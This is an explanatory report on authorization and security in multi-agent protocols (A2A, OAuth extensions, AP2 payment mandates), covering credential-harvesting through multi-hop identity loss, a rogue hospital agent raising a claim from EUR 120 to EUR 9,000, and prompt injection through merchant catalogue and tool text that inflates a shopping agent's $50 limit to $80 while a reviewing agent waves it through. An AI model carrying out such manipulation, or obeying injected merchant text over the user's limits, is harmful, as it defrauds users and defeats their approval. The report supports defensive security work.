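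For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state machine. It proposed nine attacks over two runs, and none passed the same verification. This suggests the more structured method helps, although the comparison had fewer runs.

The paper's other headline figure, an F1 score of 84.6%, is less informative. F1 combines precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, with recall, the share of real flaws that the tool found. With 11 correct findings, four false ones and M missed flaws:

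F1 = (2 × 11) / (2 × 11 + 4 + M) = 22 / (26 + M)

The result is 84.6% only if M is zero. But nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws, so M can include only those the reviewers knew about. If the specification had another 11 flaws that no run proposed, the score would be 59.5%.

The tool may well have missed some attacks. When the researchers tested its model-building stages on 14 other protocols with known state machines, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. If the A2A model is also missing transitions, the search could overlook attacks that depend on them.

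## A reimbursement claim passed through four agents, and what the signatures prove

The other flaw that the *A2ABreak* researchers reported to A2A's maintainers affects requests that pass through several agents. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to check the tax on an invoice. The purchasing agent gives the job to an outside bookkeeping agent, which gives part of it to a tax agent.

The tax agent can authenticate the bookkeeping agent, which logged in to send the request. But an A2A message doesn't carry the identity of the user who started the work. An agent learns who is calling only from the login, and each step from one agent to the next has its own login. So the tax agent doesn't learn that an employee made the original request, or what that employee permitted.

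### A request for credentials from an unknown agent

The researchers call this problem multi-hop identity loss and show how an attacker could use it to collect credentials. A2A lets an agent pause a task when it needs further authorization, such as when the tax agent needs access to the company's account with a tax-filing service. The bookkeeping agent then passes notice of the pause to the purchasing agent, which passes it to the employee.

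This A2A notice has no field for the agent that needs access, or for the chain of agents behind it. The employee sees a request that seems to come from the purchasing agent, obtains a credential from the tax-filing service and hands it over. The credential then travels down the chain, and an attacker who controls the bookkeeping agent can keep a copy for later use. The attacker could probably also make up the request, since the employee can't tell which agent it came from.

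The conventional checks all pass. Each agent logs in to the next with genuine credentials and is allowed to send it work, and a pause for authorization is a valid state for a task. None of these checks shows which agent will use the new credential. The tax-filing service can't check this either, because the protocol gives it no information about the chain. The specification requires agents to protect credentials sent this way, but the researchers argue that nobody can enforce that requirement in a chain, because A2A doesn't identify the agent that should receive the credentials.

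As with context injection, the evidence comes from a formal model. The researchers described the rules in TLA+, a language for modelling how a system changes step by step. Its checking software found a sequence of permitted steps that broke the intended protection, and found none after they added a signed record of the originator and the chain. The attack also requires the employee to hand over a credential, and a careful employee might refuse without knowing who wanted it.

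### Four agents and three layers of protection

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests a way of passing authority along a chain of agents. In the experiment, a reimbursement client starts a claim for medical costs. A patient agent writes the authorization, which sets the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the permitted action. A hospital agent validates the claim, and an insurance agent makes the final decision. The medical data are invented, and the route is fixed in advance, so no agent chooses whom to involve.

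The team started with a plain A2A workflow and added three layers, one at a time. The first, caller context, uses Secure Passport, an A2A extension that lets a caller attach structured information to a request. The hospital agent, for example, attaches references to the patient, the claim and the coverage, along with the result of its validation. It signs this information with a private key that only it holds, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the hospital agent supplied the information, but not that the patient authorised the claim.

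The next layer carries evidence of that authority from agent to agent:

E = (o, h(Cₒ), h(A), D, t₁, t₂, n_A, v)

Here o identifies the origin of the workflow, Cₒ is the context from that origin, A is the authorization, and D lists the delegations so far. The evidence is valid from time t₁ to t₂, n_A is a number that can be used only once, and v is the format version. The function h is a hash, which reduces data to a short fingerprint. Changing the amount in A by one euro changes h(A) completely.

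To protect the evidence, the software computes a tag τ with a secret key K:

τ = HMAC(K, E)

HMAC is a standard function that mixes a key, K, into a hash to produce a tag. Anyone who holds K can recompute the tag and compare it with the one that arrived. Someone who alters the evidence without K can't produce a matching tag. In the prototype, every component that creates or checks evidence shares the same K.

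When the evidence reaches the insurance agent with an authorization A′, the software requires all of the following:

h(A′) = h(A)

t₁ ≤ now ≤ t₂

n_A ∉ R_A

R_A is the set of authorization numbers already used. The software also checks that D names the expected agents in the expected order and ends at the insurance agent.

The last layer protects each request separately. When agent i sends a request to agent j, it uses its private key to sign:

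Sᵢⱼ = (i, j, message ID, t, n_R, h(text), h(metadata))

The time t and the single-use number n_R are unique to this request. The metadata include the authorization, the evidence and the caller context, so changing any of these, or the text, invalidates the signature. The signature identifies the sender of the current request, while the evidence shows what authority the request inherits. A receiver needs both, since a genuine sender may lack authority, and someone else may attach genuine evidence to their own message.

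If any required check fails, the receiving agent's software stops before it acts on the request or forwards it.

### Why one claim needs two single-use numbers

In a replay attack, someone sends a valid message a second time. The prototype keeps separate records for n_R and n_A because a new request can reuse an old authorization. If the hospital agent submits the same EUR 120 authorization again in a newly signed request, n_R is new and the signature is valid, so the insurer could pay twice if the prototype recorded only request numbers. The insurance agent rejects the claim because n_A is already in R_A.

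This protection works for a single running copy of the insurance agent. The prototype keeps its records in memory, so it loses them on a restart and doesn't share them between copies. The researchers didn't test or make claims about duplicates that arrive at the same moment. A real insurer would need a permanent, shared record that lets the agent check a number and mark it as used in one step.

### What the checks caught

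The researchers tried 15 attacks, and the prototype rejected 14:

| Attack | Number of conditions | Result | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretend to be another sender | 1 | Rejected | Request signature |
| Change the text or attached data | 3 | Rejected | Hashes in the signed request |
| Change a field of the authorization | 5 | Rejected | Hash of the authorization |
| Add an agent or change the destination | 2 | Rejected | Delegation path |
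| Replay a request or its evidence | 2 | Rejected | Single-use numbers |
| Use expired evidence | 1 | Rejected | Validity period |
| Add a permission at one hop | 1 | Accepted | None |

Five of the 15 attacks make the same kind of change to different fields, so the total makes the testing look a little broader than it was. The team also repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and all 500 attempts failed. The researchers point out that these repetitions show the code behaves consistently but don't estimate how often an unfamiliar attack would succeed. All 400 legitimate runs went through.

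The protection was cheap:

| Configuration | Median security processing | Size of the message data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| With caller context | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| With evidence of authority | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| With signed requests | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

With all the layers on, 95% of runs took no more than 13.21 ms, excluding time for the network and permanent storage. Processing time is still unlikely to be the main obstacle, because a language model usually takes far longer to answer.

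### How EUR 120 became EUR 9,000

The most serious attack isn't among the 15. In a separate test, the hospital agent itself was the attacker. It had its own private key and the shared key K, and it used them as follows:

1. It changed the maximum amount in the authorization from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000.
2. It computed a new hash of the authorization and put it in the evidence.
3. It added its normal entry to the list of delegations and computed a new tag with K.
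4. It wrote a new caller context and signed a new request with its own private key.

When the request arrived, the hash matched the authorization, the tag matched the evidence, the route was correct and the hospital agent's signature was genuine. The claim passed every check even though its limit was 75 times the original.

The HMAC function worked correctly. A valid tag proves only that someone with the key made it:

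valid tag ⇒ a holder of K made it

valid tag ⇏ the authorization is unchanged since the origin

With a shared key, any agent that can check the evidence can also rewrite it. A signature that only the originator can make would close this gap. Suppose the patient agent signs the parts of the evidence that should never change, using its private key kₒ:

σₒ = Sign(kₒ, (o, h(Cₒ), h(A), t₁, t₂, n_A, v))

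This signature can't cover the list D, because D grows at each hop, so each agent would sign its own entry. To check the patient agent's signature, the insurance agent would need only the patient agent's public key, which can't be used to make signatures. If the hospital agent then changed the limit to EUR 9,000, the new hash wouldn't match the signed one, and the hospital agent couldn't replace the signature.

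This signature would prove what the patient agent permitted, but not that the patient agreed to it. In the prototype, the patient agent writes the authorization, and the patient's delegation to that agent is only a symbolic entry. If someone misled the agent into writing EUR 9,000, every later check would protect the wrong figure. Payment mandates are meant to solve this by having the user sign the order.

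### Authority that grows along a valid path

The one successful attack among the 15 added a permission called "approve_reimbursement" to what the patient agent had delegated to the hospital agent. The prototype accepted the change because its path check looks only at which agents are in the chain and where the chain ends:

valid path ⇏ Scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Scopeᵢ

Scopeᵢ is the set of permissions at hop i, and ⊆ means that every permission in the later set is also in the earlier one. This is attenuation, the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as agents pass it on. An agent with permission to submit a claim and read its status may pass on either permission or both, but it can't pass on permission to approve the claim, which it never had.

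Donno and colleagues tested the path check in isolation. In the full system, an agent that holds K could exploit the gap, but an outsider without K couldn't, because changing the scope also requires a new tag.

To close the gap, the software can compare each set of permissions with the one before it, and do the same for numerical limits:

amountᵢ₊₁ ≤ amountᵢ

The comparison is easy for amounts, dates and exact names, but harder when one permission includes another under a different name. Software can't determine whether "manage claims" includes approving them unless someone has defined the relationship.

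An attenuation check alone wouldn't have stopped the EUR 9,000 claim. The hospital agent rewrote the original limit, so the software would have compared 9,000 with 9,000. A secure chain needs both the originator's signature, to fix the starting amount, and the attenuation check, to keep later amounts from exceeding it.

Macaroons, a type of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, offer another way to enforce attenuation. The insurer would create the first token with a key K₀ that it never shares. Any later holder could add a restriction, called a caveat, and compute a new tag from the old one:

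τ₀ = HMAC(K₀, token ID)

τᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(τᵢ, caveatᵢ₊₁)

The patient agent could add "at most EUR 120" and pass on the token with only the new tag, τ₁. The hospital agent could add further restrictions, but it couldn't remove the EUR 120 limit without τ₀, which it can't calculate from τ₁. The insurer would recompute the sequence of tags from K₀ and accept the claim only if it satisfied every restriction. Macaroons use the same HMAC function as the prototype, but the intermediaries never hold the original key. A basic macaroon doesn't show which agent added each restriction, so it gives a weaker audit trail than separate signatures.

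### Asking a server to write the record

Many companies already have a system that could keep this record. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a person authorise a program to act for them without giving it their password. A login server, called the authorization server, signs and issues a token that the program presents to other services.

OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 extension, lets a program trade one token for another. Before calling the insurer, the hospital agent would send the token it had received to the authorization server. The server would sign a new token naming the patient as the subject and the hospital agent as the actor, and could list earlier actors inside the actor field. If the new token also contained the EUR 120 limit, the hospital agent couldn't raise the limit because it wouldn't have the server's signing key. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests,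 provides structured fields for such limits.

Token Exchange can therefore identify the original user, but it gives weaker information about the agents the request passed through. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) states that the actor field names each agent but not the limits that applied at each hop. The server also writes the field without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated the work. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) states that earlier actors "remain informational only". It proposes six ways to record and check a chain, which disclose different amounts about who took part.

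Inside one organisation, a service can lock the details of a request at the start. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a signed token that contains the user's identity and selected details, such as an amount, and usually lasts minutes or less. Every program in the chain receives the same token, and a program that changed EUR 120 to EUR 9,000 would invalidate the signature. These tokens work only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls. A hospital and an insurer would normally have separate trust domains.

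*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) explains how to cross that boundary. The hospital agent asks the hospital's authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the insurer's authorization server. The insurer's server checks the grant and issues a token for the insurance agent. The insurer must already trust the hospital server's key.

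The hospital's server may add, remove or change details when it writes the grant, so it can leave out private information that the insurer doesn't need. But a dishonest hospital that controlled its own server could write EUR 9,000, unless the insurer also required proof from the patient's side. Token Exchange protects against a rogue hospital agent, but the insurer still has to trust the hospital's server.

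### Tokens that a thief can't use

An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, which is why the bookkeeping agent in the earlier example could benefit from a copy. *A2ABreak* recommends sender-constrained tokens, which work only for the agent that holds a particular private key. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the authorization server links a token to a public key. Each time the agent uses the token, it signs a short statement with the matching private key. Mutual TLS instead links the token to the certificate the agent uses to open the connection.

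The bookkeeping agent couldn't use a copied token that was linked to the tax agent's key. But the tax-filing service would first need information showing that the tax agent was the intended user, so the notice to the employee would still have to identify that agent. The researchers would also restrict each token to the service meant to accept it.

Sender-constrained tokens wouldn't have stopped the hospital agent, because it used its own key throughout. DPoP's signed statement covers the method and address of a request, but not its body. HTTP Message Signatures, a separate standard, can cover the body by signing a hash of it, much as the prototype's signed requests do.

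The employee also needs a reliable description of what they are approving. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes an early draft in which the service that receives a sensitive request signs a description of the exact operation. The agents relay the description unchanged, and an authorization server gets approval from the right person. The resulting token covers only that operation. An agent in the middle could not describe a large transfer as a routine login, although it could still fail to pass the request on. DeCock works for Duende, which sells identity software.

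### Delegation systems designed for agents

Donno and colleagues compare their prototype with six delegation systems that other researchers designed for agents. South and colleagues propose a framework for people to delegate to agents. SAGA registers agents and controls which ones may contact each other. HDP attaches a person's authorization to a growing list of delegations, and Progent restricts the tools an agent can call. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) and the Agent Passport System (APS) combine an agent's identity with a record of delegation.

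| System | Shows where authority began | Covers several hops | Enforces attenuation | Tested with A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Depends on policy | No |
| SAGA | No | No | No | Yes |
| HDP | Yes | Yes | Left to the application | Partly |
| Progent | No | No | Yes | No |
| AIP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Connection specified |
| APS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Donno and colleagues | If all key holders are honest | If all key holders are honest | No | Yes |

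AIP and APS come closest to closing both gaps, but the comparison covers what each system is designed to do and includes no completed A2A evaluation of either. Running the EUR 9,000 attack against both would be a useful next test.

### Where standards work stands

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains OAuth and many other internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft to it, so a document on its website may be close to approval or may have no support at all. The main pieces are at very different stages:

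| Document | What it contributes | Latest known status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Names the user and the acting program | Published in 2020 |
| DPoP | Makes a stolen token unusable without its key | Published in 2023 |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | Carries identity between organisations | Approved; waiting for publication in August |
| Transaction Tokens | Fixes a request's details within an organisation | Working group agreed; waiting for write-up in August |
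| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Explains how to combine existing standards for agents | Adopted by a working group by September |
| Delegation Chain and Actor Chains | Record or verify the steps of a delegation | Individual proposals in June |

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, argue that existing standards cover much of what agents need. They propose that agents use short-lived credentials, obtain tokens through OAuth and keep audit logs that let an investigator reconstruct the whole chain. The IETF's group on workload identity, which deals with how running programs identify themselves, has since adopted the draft under a new name.

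Support for attenuation is less settled. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) combines it with Token Exchange and sender-constrained tokens. In June 2026, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page listed another proposal, *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*. Both were individual drafts at the time.

The number of proposals has become a problem. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher counted 32 drafts about agents in six months, seven of them on how delegation should work. Participants complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem. By August, DeCock was citing a count of more than 70 individual drafts on all subjects before the OAuth group.

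Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group spent several meetings in September examining whether OAuth's older assumptions still hold for agents, with more planned for October. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that agent identification was again a recurring theme at the IETF's next full meeting, in San Francisco. A separate effort to form a group on agent communication has support but no agreed scope. Forkast reported that participants at a July session voted 154 to 51 to create the group and 124 to 38 against its proposed scope.

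The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for November on NIST's next steps.

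### Authentic words and the model that reads them

Even with finished standards and honest servers, the insurance agent's model would have to interpret the hospital agent's message. The signature shows that the hospital agent sent exactly those words, but how the model acts on them also depends on the insurance agent's own context, which the hospital agent can't see or sign.

An agent usually receives its task, which Kasselman and colleagues call a mission, in ordinary language. Someone or something has to translate that mission into specific permissions before the agent requests access, and their draft doesn't define how. The draft does forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so that an injected prompt can't make the model reveal them. But the agent's software still uses those credentials to carry out the model's decisions. Sweeney (2026) warns in *Credential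 Delegation for AI Agents* that a compromised prompt can direct an agent to misuse any credential it holds.

Suppose the hospital agent's signed message describes a treatment as a continuation of one the insurer approved in March. If the insurance agent's context contains a genuine March approval for physiotherapy, the model may correctly accept a claim for more sessions. If an attacker has planted a false record of that approval, the same message may lead the model to accept a claim it should refuse. Some of the experiments on displayed identity suggest that a verified sender may make the claim more persuasive. A protected EUR 120 limit would still cap the payment, because ordinary software can compare two amounts, but the hospital agent's signature can't show whether the insurer approved anything in March.

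## Signed payment orders that differ from what the user meant

In the reimbursement experiment, an agent wrote the authorization, and no signature showed that the patient had agreed to it. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user instead approves a payment order on a screen that no language model controls. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 as an open protocol that can extend A2A. The latest version, 0.2, is from April 2026. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard continues in the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

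AP2's signatures reveal any change to a payment order after signing. But a language model writes the order using everything in its context, so the order can already be wrong when the user signs it.

### Who takes part and who signs

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products, builds the order and makes the purchase. The merchant supplies the goods and the price. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods, and the merchant's payment processor handles the payment. The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reviews and approves an order. The shopping agent is expected to run on a language model, but only ordinary code may run the trusted surface.

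A mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorised. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the payee, amount and payment method, and goes to the credential provider and the payment processor.

If the user is present, the merchant signs the finished order, and the trusted surface displays it. Once the user approves, the surface signs both mandates with either the user's key or the agent provider's key. These mandates are closed, meaning they apply to one specific order.

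If the user wants the agent to buy something later, they instead approve limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted shops. The trusted surface signs these limits as open mandates, which also contain the shopping agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones.

Let J be the order that the merchant signed, and h a hash function. Both closed mandates contain the same fingerprint:

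checkout_hash = transaction_id = h(J)

The fingerprint stops a thief from using a payment mandate for a different order. The merchant checks that the fingerprint matches its order and that the order obeys any limits in the open checkout mandate. The credential provider checks the signatures and the payment limits before it releases a payment credential, and the processor checks that the credential is for this order. Ordinary code must do these checks and reject any limit it doesn't recognise. To protect privacy, AP2 keeps the user's conversation with the shopping agent out of these checks, so the verifiers can't compare the order with the original request.

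### The 48 threats in *Beyond the Mandate*

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, August 2026) systematically analyzes version 0.2. It divides a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records, and identifies five ways of arranging the agents and their tools. It lists 48 threats and records who carries out each attack, which part of the system they attack, what access they need and what they want. Most of the threats involve forged authority, compromised software, mismatched transaction records or missing evidence, but the paper classifies ten as semantic manipulation, in which a valid mandate means something the user didn't intend.

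To check the list, the researchers ran STRIDE-GPT, a threat-modelling program, on the same five arrangements. Its output fully or partly matched 32 of the 48 threats and included no new ones. Two outside reviewers then judged the other 16 valid and distinct. The list is therefore probably a good catalogue of what could go wrong, but it doesn't show how often any of it would happen.

No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the team built a testbed. They also wrote a scanner that inspects code, compares the settings of different roles and sends test attacks to agents. The evidence for the ten semantic threats varies:

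| Threat | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Text from a catalogue, message or tool alters the context before signing | Demonstrated |
| Someone manipulates a tool's inputs or results | Demonstrated |
| Tool calls happen before consent or in a harmful order | In the testbed; a test attack triggered it |
| The trusted surface receives one value and a verifier uses another | In the testbed; the scanner found it in the code |
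| Several agents' permitted steps exceed the user's intent | In the testbed; the scanner missed it |
| A tool's description carries malicious instructions | In the testbed; the scanner missed it |
| A long conversation weakens the agent's standing instructions | In the testbed; the scanner missed it |
| Persuasive language enters memory or lowers another agent's defences | Analysis only |
| The agent fills in missing limits instead of asking | Analysis only |
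| The summary that the user reads differs from the signed fields | Analysis only |

The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that a threat is impractical, because the researchers demonstrated only the eight threats that they scored as high risk. Their score averages a conventional severity rating with a rating for ten features of agents, then multiplies by 0.97 because nobody has yet seen the attacks in real use. For altered context, this gives:

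(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

High risk starts at 7.0, so rating one agent feature half a point lower would have reduced the score to 6.9, or medium risk. But eight independent raters reproduced the original risk band in 111 of 120 ratings, so the scoring is fairly consistent.

### How a $50 limit became $80

In the main demonstration, a user asks a shopping agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 and then leaves it to work alone. The purchase and its prices are invented. The merchant is dishonest and wants permission to charge more:

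| Stage | Price limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | $50 | The user asks for the camera |
| Catalogue | $50 | The merchant's terms claim that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout |
| Quote | $50 | The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee |
| Draft mandate | **$80** | The shopping agent copies the top of the range into the mandate and adds no restriction on who may receive the money |
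| Internal review | $80 | A second agent compares the draft with the request and accepts the merchant's explanation |
| Approval | $80 | The trusted surface shows an expected price of $50, with the $80 limit as "headroom", and the user approves |
| Purchase | $80 | The merchant signs an order for the same camera at $80, and the shopping agent signs the closed mandates |

The $80 changed meaning when the shopping agent drafted the mandate. Until then, it was only a merchant's claim about what a purchase might need. The reviewing agent should have caught the change, but a software update had altered its instructions. Before the update, it had to raise an alert whenever an amount exceeded the user's limit, but afterward it could accept an exception that the context seemed to justify.

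Every later check passes. The credential provider checks that the price is no higher than the limit in the signed mandate, and both are $80. The limit in the user's request was $50. The provider's check protects the user only if the mandate's limit is no higher than the user's, which the provider can't confirm because it doesn't have the user's limit. The signatures are genuine, and the fingerprints match because everyone is dealing with the same $80 order.

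The user agreed to pay $80 because of a false explanation, which was more believable because the reviewing agent gave no warning. Arguably, the user still agreed to that amount, since it was on the screen. The paper reports no tests of the screen on real users and no success rate for the attack, so the demonstration shows how the attack could work, but not how often it would.

### Permitted steps that add up to an unpermitted purchase

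A purchase can also exceed what the user wanted even when every agent involved stays within its permissions. Aviv and colleagues include this threat but don't demonstrate it. Suppose the user wants to spend $50 in total. One agent is allowed to spend up to $50 on a camera, another up to $15 on accessories, and a third up to $12 on delivery. They spend $48, $14 and $11, so the order comes to $73.

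If the agents' limits add up to more than the user's limit L, total spending can exceed L even when every agent i keeps its spending xᵢ within its own limit Lᵢ. Here the agents' limits add up to $77.

AP2 can catch this if the payment mandate limits the whole order to $50, but not if the shopping agent calculates the limit by adding up what its helpers may spend. AP2 also offers a budget for repeated purchases, which requires the verifier to keep a running total of earlier payments.

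One open mandate could also lead to two separate $50 orders. AP2 forbids the shopping agent from approving a second order until it has proof that the first one failed, but AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, which might break that rule. AP2 allows credential providers to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require it, so a provider that wants to protect its users should reject them.

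Some combinations of choices have effects that can't be measured by a total. Suppose one agent is allowed to include refurbished cameras when new ones are scarce, and another is allowed to choose a final-sale discount. Both choices are reasonable, but together they leave the user with a refurbished camera that can't be returned. The order breaks no limit, because the price could be well under $50 and the user never mentioned returns.

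Someone would have to compare the finished order with the whole request to notice this. Ding and colleagues had a similar problem in their computer tasks, where one piece of a job didn't show what the whole job would do. The scanner also missed this threat in every run with each of its three methods.

### A signed item that the user never saw

AP2 lets the shopping agent hide parts of a mandate from parties that don't need them. The signed mandate contains a hash of each hidden detail. When the agent reveals a detail to a merchant, the merchant can hash it and confirm that the result is in the signed mandate.

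This creates a risk that the trusted surface receives one value and the merchant later uses another. Suppose a mandate's list of acceptable items contains two hashes, one for a new camera and one for a refurbished camera. A faulty trusted surface receives only the new camera's details, shows them to the user, and signs the whole list. The shopping agent later reveals only the refurbished camera to the merchant, whose check passes because that camera's hash is on the signed list.

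The merchant has no reason to suspect the hash that remains hidden, because AP2 allows the trusted surface to add decoy hashes for privacy. A legitimate mandate can therefore contain hashes that nobody ever explains.

To fix this, the trusted surface should refuse any hash whose contents it hasn't displayed, except for decoys it made itself. Aviv and colleagues state the same rule more generally, saying that the surface should sign only what it has shown.

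### Faults that cryptography can repair

The hidden camera is a binding fault, because the system doesn't tie what the user sees to what the merchant uses. Cryptography is well suited to fixing such faults. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from payments in stablecoins, digital currencies that usually track the dollar. AP2 can settle these payments through x402, a protocol in which an agent attaches a signed payment authorization to a request.

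In the usual version, the signature covers the payer, payee, amount, validity period and a random single-use number, but not the order. Someone can therefore present the payment for one order as payment for another at the same price. This worked in all 300 trials on local copies of real payment software. The researchers then replaced the random number with a hash of the mandate's terms:

n = h(terms)

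The substitution failed in all 300 trials because a different order gives a different hash. The analysis doesn't cover manipulation before signing, and the same repair wouldn't help against it. In the camera purchase, a hash of the terms would protect the $80 limit.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested both kinds of fault on AP2's own sample software. A dishonest merchant put text in product descriptions, and a Gemini Flash-Lite model ran the shopping agent:

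| What the merchant's text changed | Success rate | Can a consistency check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | 90% of 50 | Yes, by tying each lookup to the logged-in user |
| The items or prices in the order | 56% of 50 | Yes, by comparing the order with the displayed listing |
| Which product the agent chose | 73.3% of 90 | No |

In the last attack, the merchant's text claimed, for example, that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The text contained no instruction. The agent then chose a real product at its displayed price, so the order matched the listing. The researchers ran their consistency checks on 68 orders from successful attacks, and the checks rejected none.

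The first two rates come from wording that the researchers had improved over three rounds, so they estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve. The lookup attack, for example, started at 32%. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an earlier test of a shopping agent built on AP2's design, had reached the same general conclusion about mandates, describing them as protecting a payment's execution but not the reasoning behind it.

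The success rate of the false product claim varied widely by model. It succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on 17 Google models, 41.1% on GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim or suggest another option. Better training can evidently reduce such misinterpretation, but a bank that receives a valid mandate can't tell from the signature whether the model that chose the product is easily misled.

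The assistant's response also depended on how the text reached it. Google's consumer assistant rejected the false claim in all eight trials when a user pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it read the same sentence on a web page.

### Proposed countermeasures

For the camera purchase, Aviv and colleagues would label the merchant's text with its source and treat it only as information. A merchant could report a higher price, but its text could never justify a higher limit. Ordinary software would enforce the old rule about raising an alert, so editing a prompt could not weaken it. The trusted surface would clearly show the exact maximum and whether the money could go to any recipient, and it would reject a limit above the user's own figure. That last check would have stopped the attack if the trusted surface had received the $50 figure from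 the user rather than through the shopping agent's summary.

False product claims are harder to stop because the order contains no error. Louck and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm when the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match and the user has set no budget. This check flagged all 68 manipulated orders. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product without a stated budget, but none of the eight with one. Like other approvals outside the model, it works only if the user reads the question. It also misses false claims that promote the cheapest product.

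AP2's existing limits also block some manipulated orders. Louck and colleagues tested them on manipulated orders from 27 models. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices. But the ceiling accepted all 597 orders with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no such limits and relies on the user to check the final order.

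### The response from AP2's maintainers

Google accepted the report about payment-method lookups as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer. The fix was still in progress when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper, and the reports about false product claims were under review. AP2's maintainers don't appear to have responded publicly to *Beyond the Mandate*.

AP2's security guidance assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and relies on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. This is sensible because a manipulated agent with a genuine $50 limit can't lose more than $50 on an order. The protection is much weaker when the agent is manipulated before the user approves the limit, as in the camera purchase.

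### The case for mandates

Even so, a mandate is much easier to check than a conversation. Software can compare $80 with $50 in one line of code, but it can't reliably work out what "go ahead with the transfer we agreed" permits. Each verifier can also apply the limits without trusting the shopping agent or knowing which model it uses.

Mandates also help after something goes wrong, because a card company can check which order the user approved instead of choosing between the user's memory and the merchant's. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents need verifiable human authorization and limits before people will trust them with purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment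 cards, is developing a way for card companies to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants are for shopping agents, points out that mandates are strong evidence of the facts they contain but don't show that the order matched the person's request. In a dispute over the camera, the mandate would support the merchant, because it contains the $80 limit but not the catalogue text that led to it. Aviv and colleagues suggest tying the relevant context to the mandate. An investigator could then see what the agent had read, which would help the user prove that the merchant had misled the agent.

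Explicit fields also need an agreed meaning. AP2 defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, which makes $100.50 "10050", but the example below the definition has "100.50". A program that follows the definition and one that follows the example would interpret the same signed number as amounts that differ by a factor of 100.

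## Getting agents to agree on what their terms mean

Two honest agents can interpret the same word differently, as with the ambiguous price field in AP2. Two companies' agents may use the same message format, log in correctly and still act on different meanings of "deadline".

### Shared fields with different working meanings

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* at the Gradient Institute for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The framework examines what can go wrong when agents work across organisational boundaries. It uses the term "semantic divergence" for cases where agents share a vocabulary, such as field names, status flags and units, but interpret it differently. Even in a structured message, a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean something different to each agent.

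Suppose a retailer's agent orders 500 lamps from a manufacturer's agent, with a deadline of 30 June. In the retailer's systems, a deadline is the day the goods must reach the warehouse, but in the manufacturer's, it is the day they must leave the factory. The manufacturer ships the lamps on 30 June and its agent marks the order as on time, but the lamps reach the warehouse a week later. The order passed the usual checks because the retailer's agent was genuine, it was allowed to place orders, and 30 June is a valid date.

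Reid and colleagues call this a silent failure, because each agent acts on its own interpretation and neither has any reason to report an error. If one company ran both agents, an engineer could compare their instructions and find the mismatch, but when the agents belong to different companies, neither company can see how the other's agent works.

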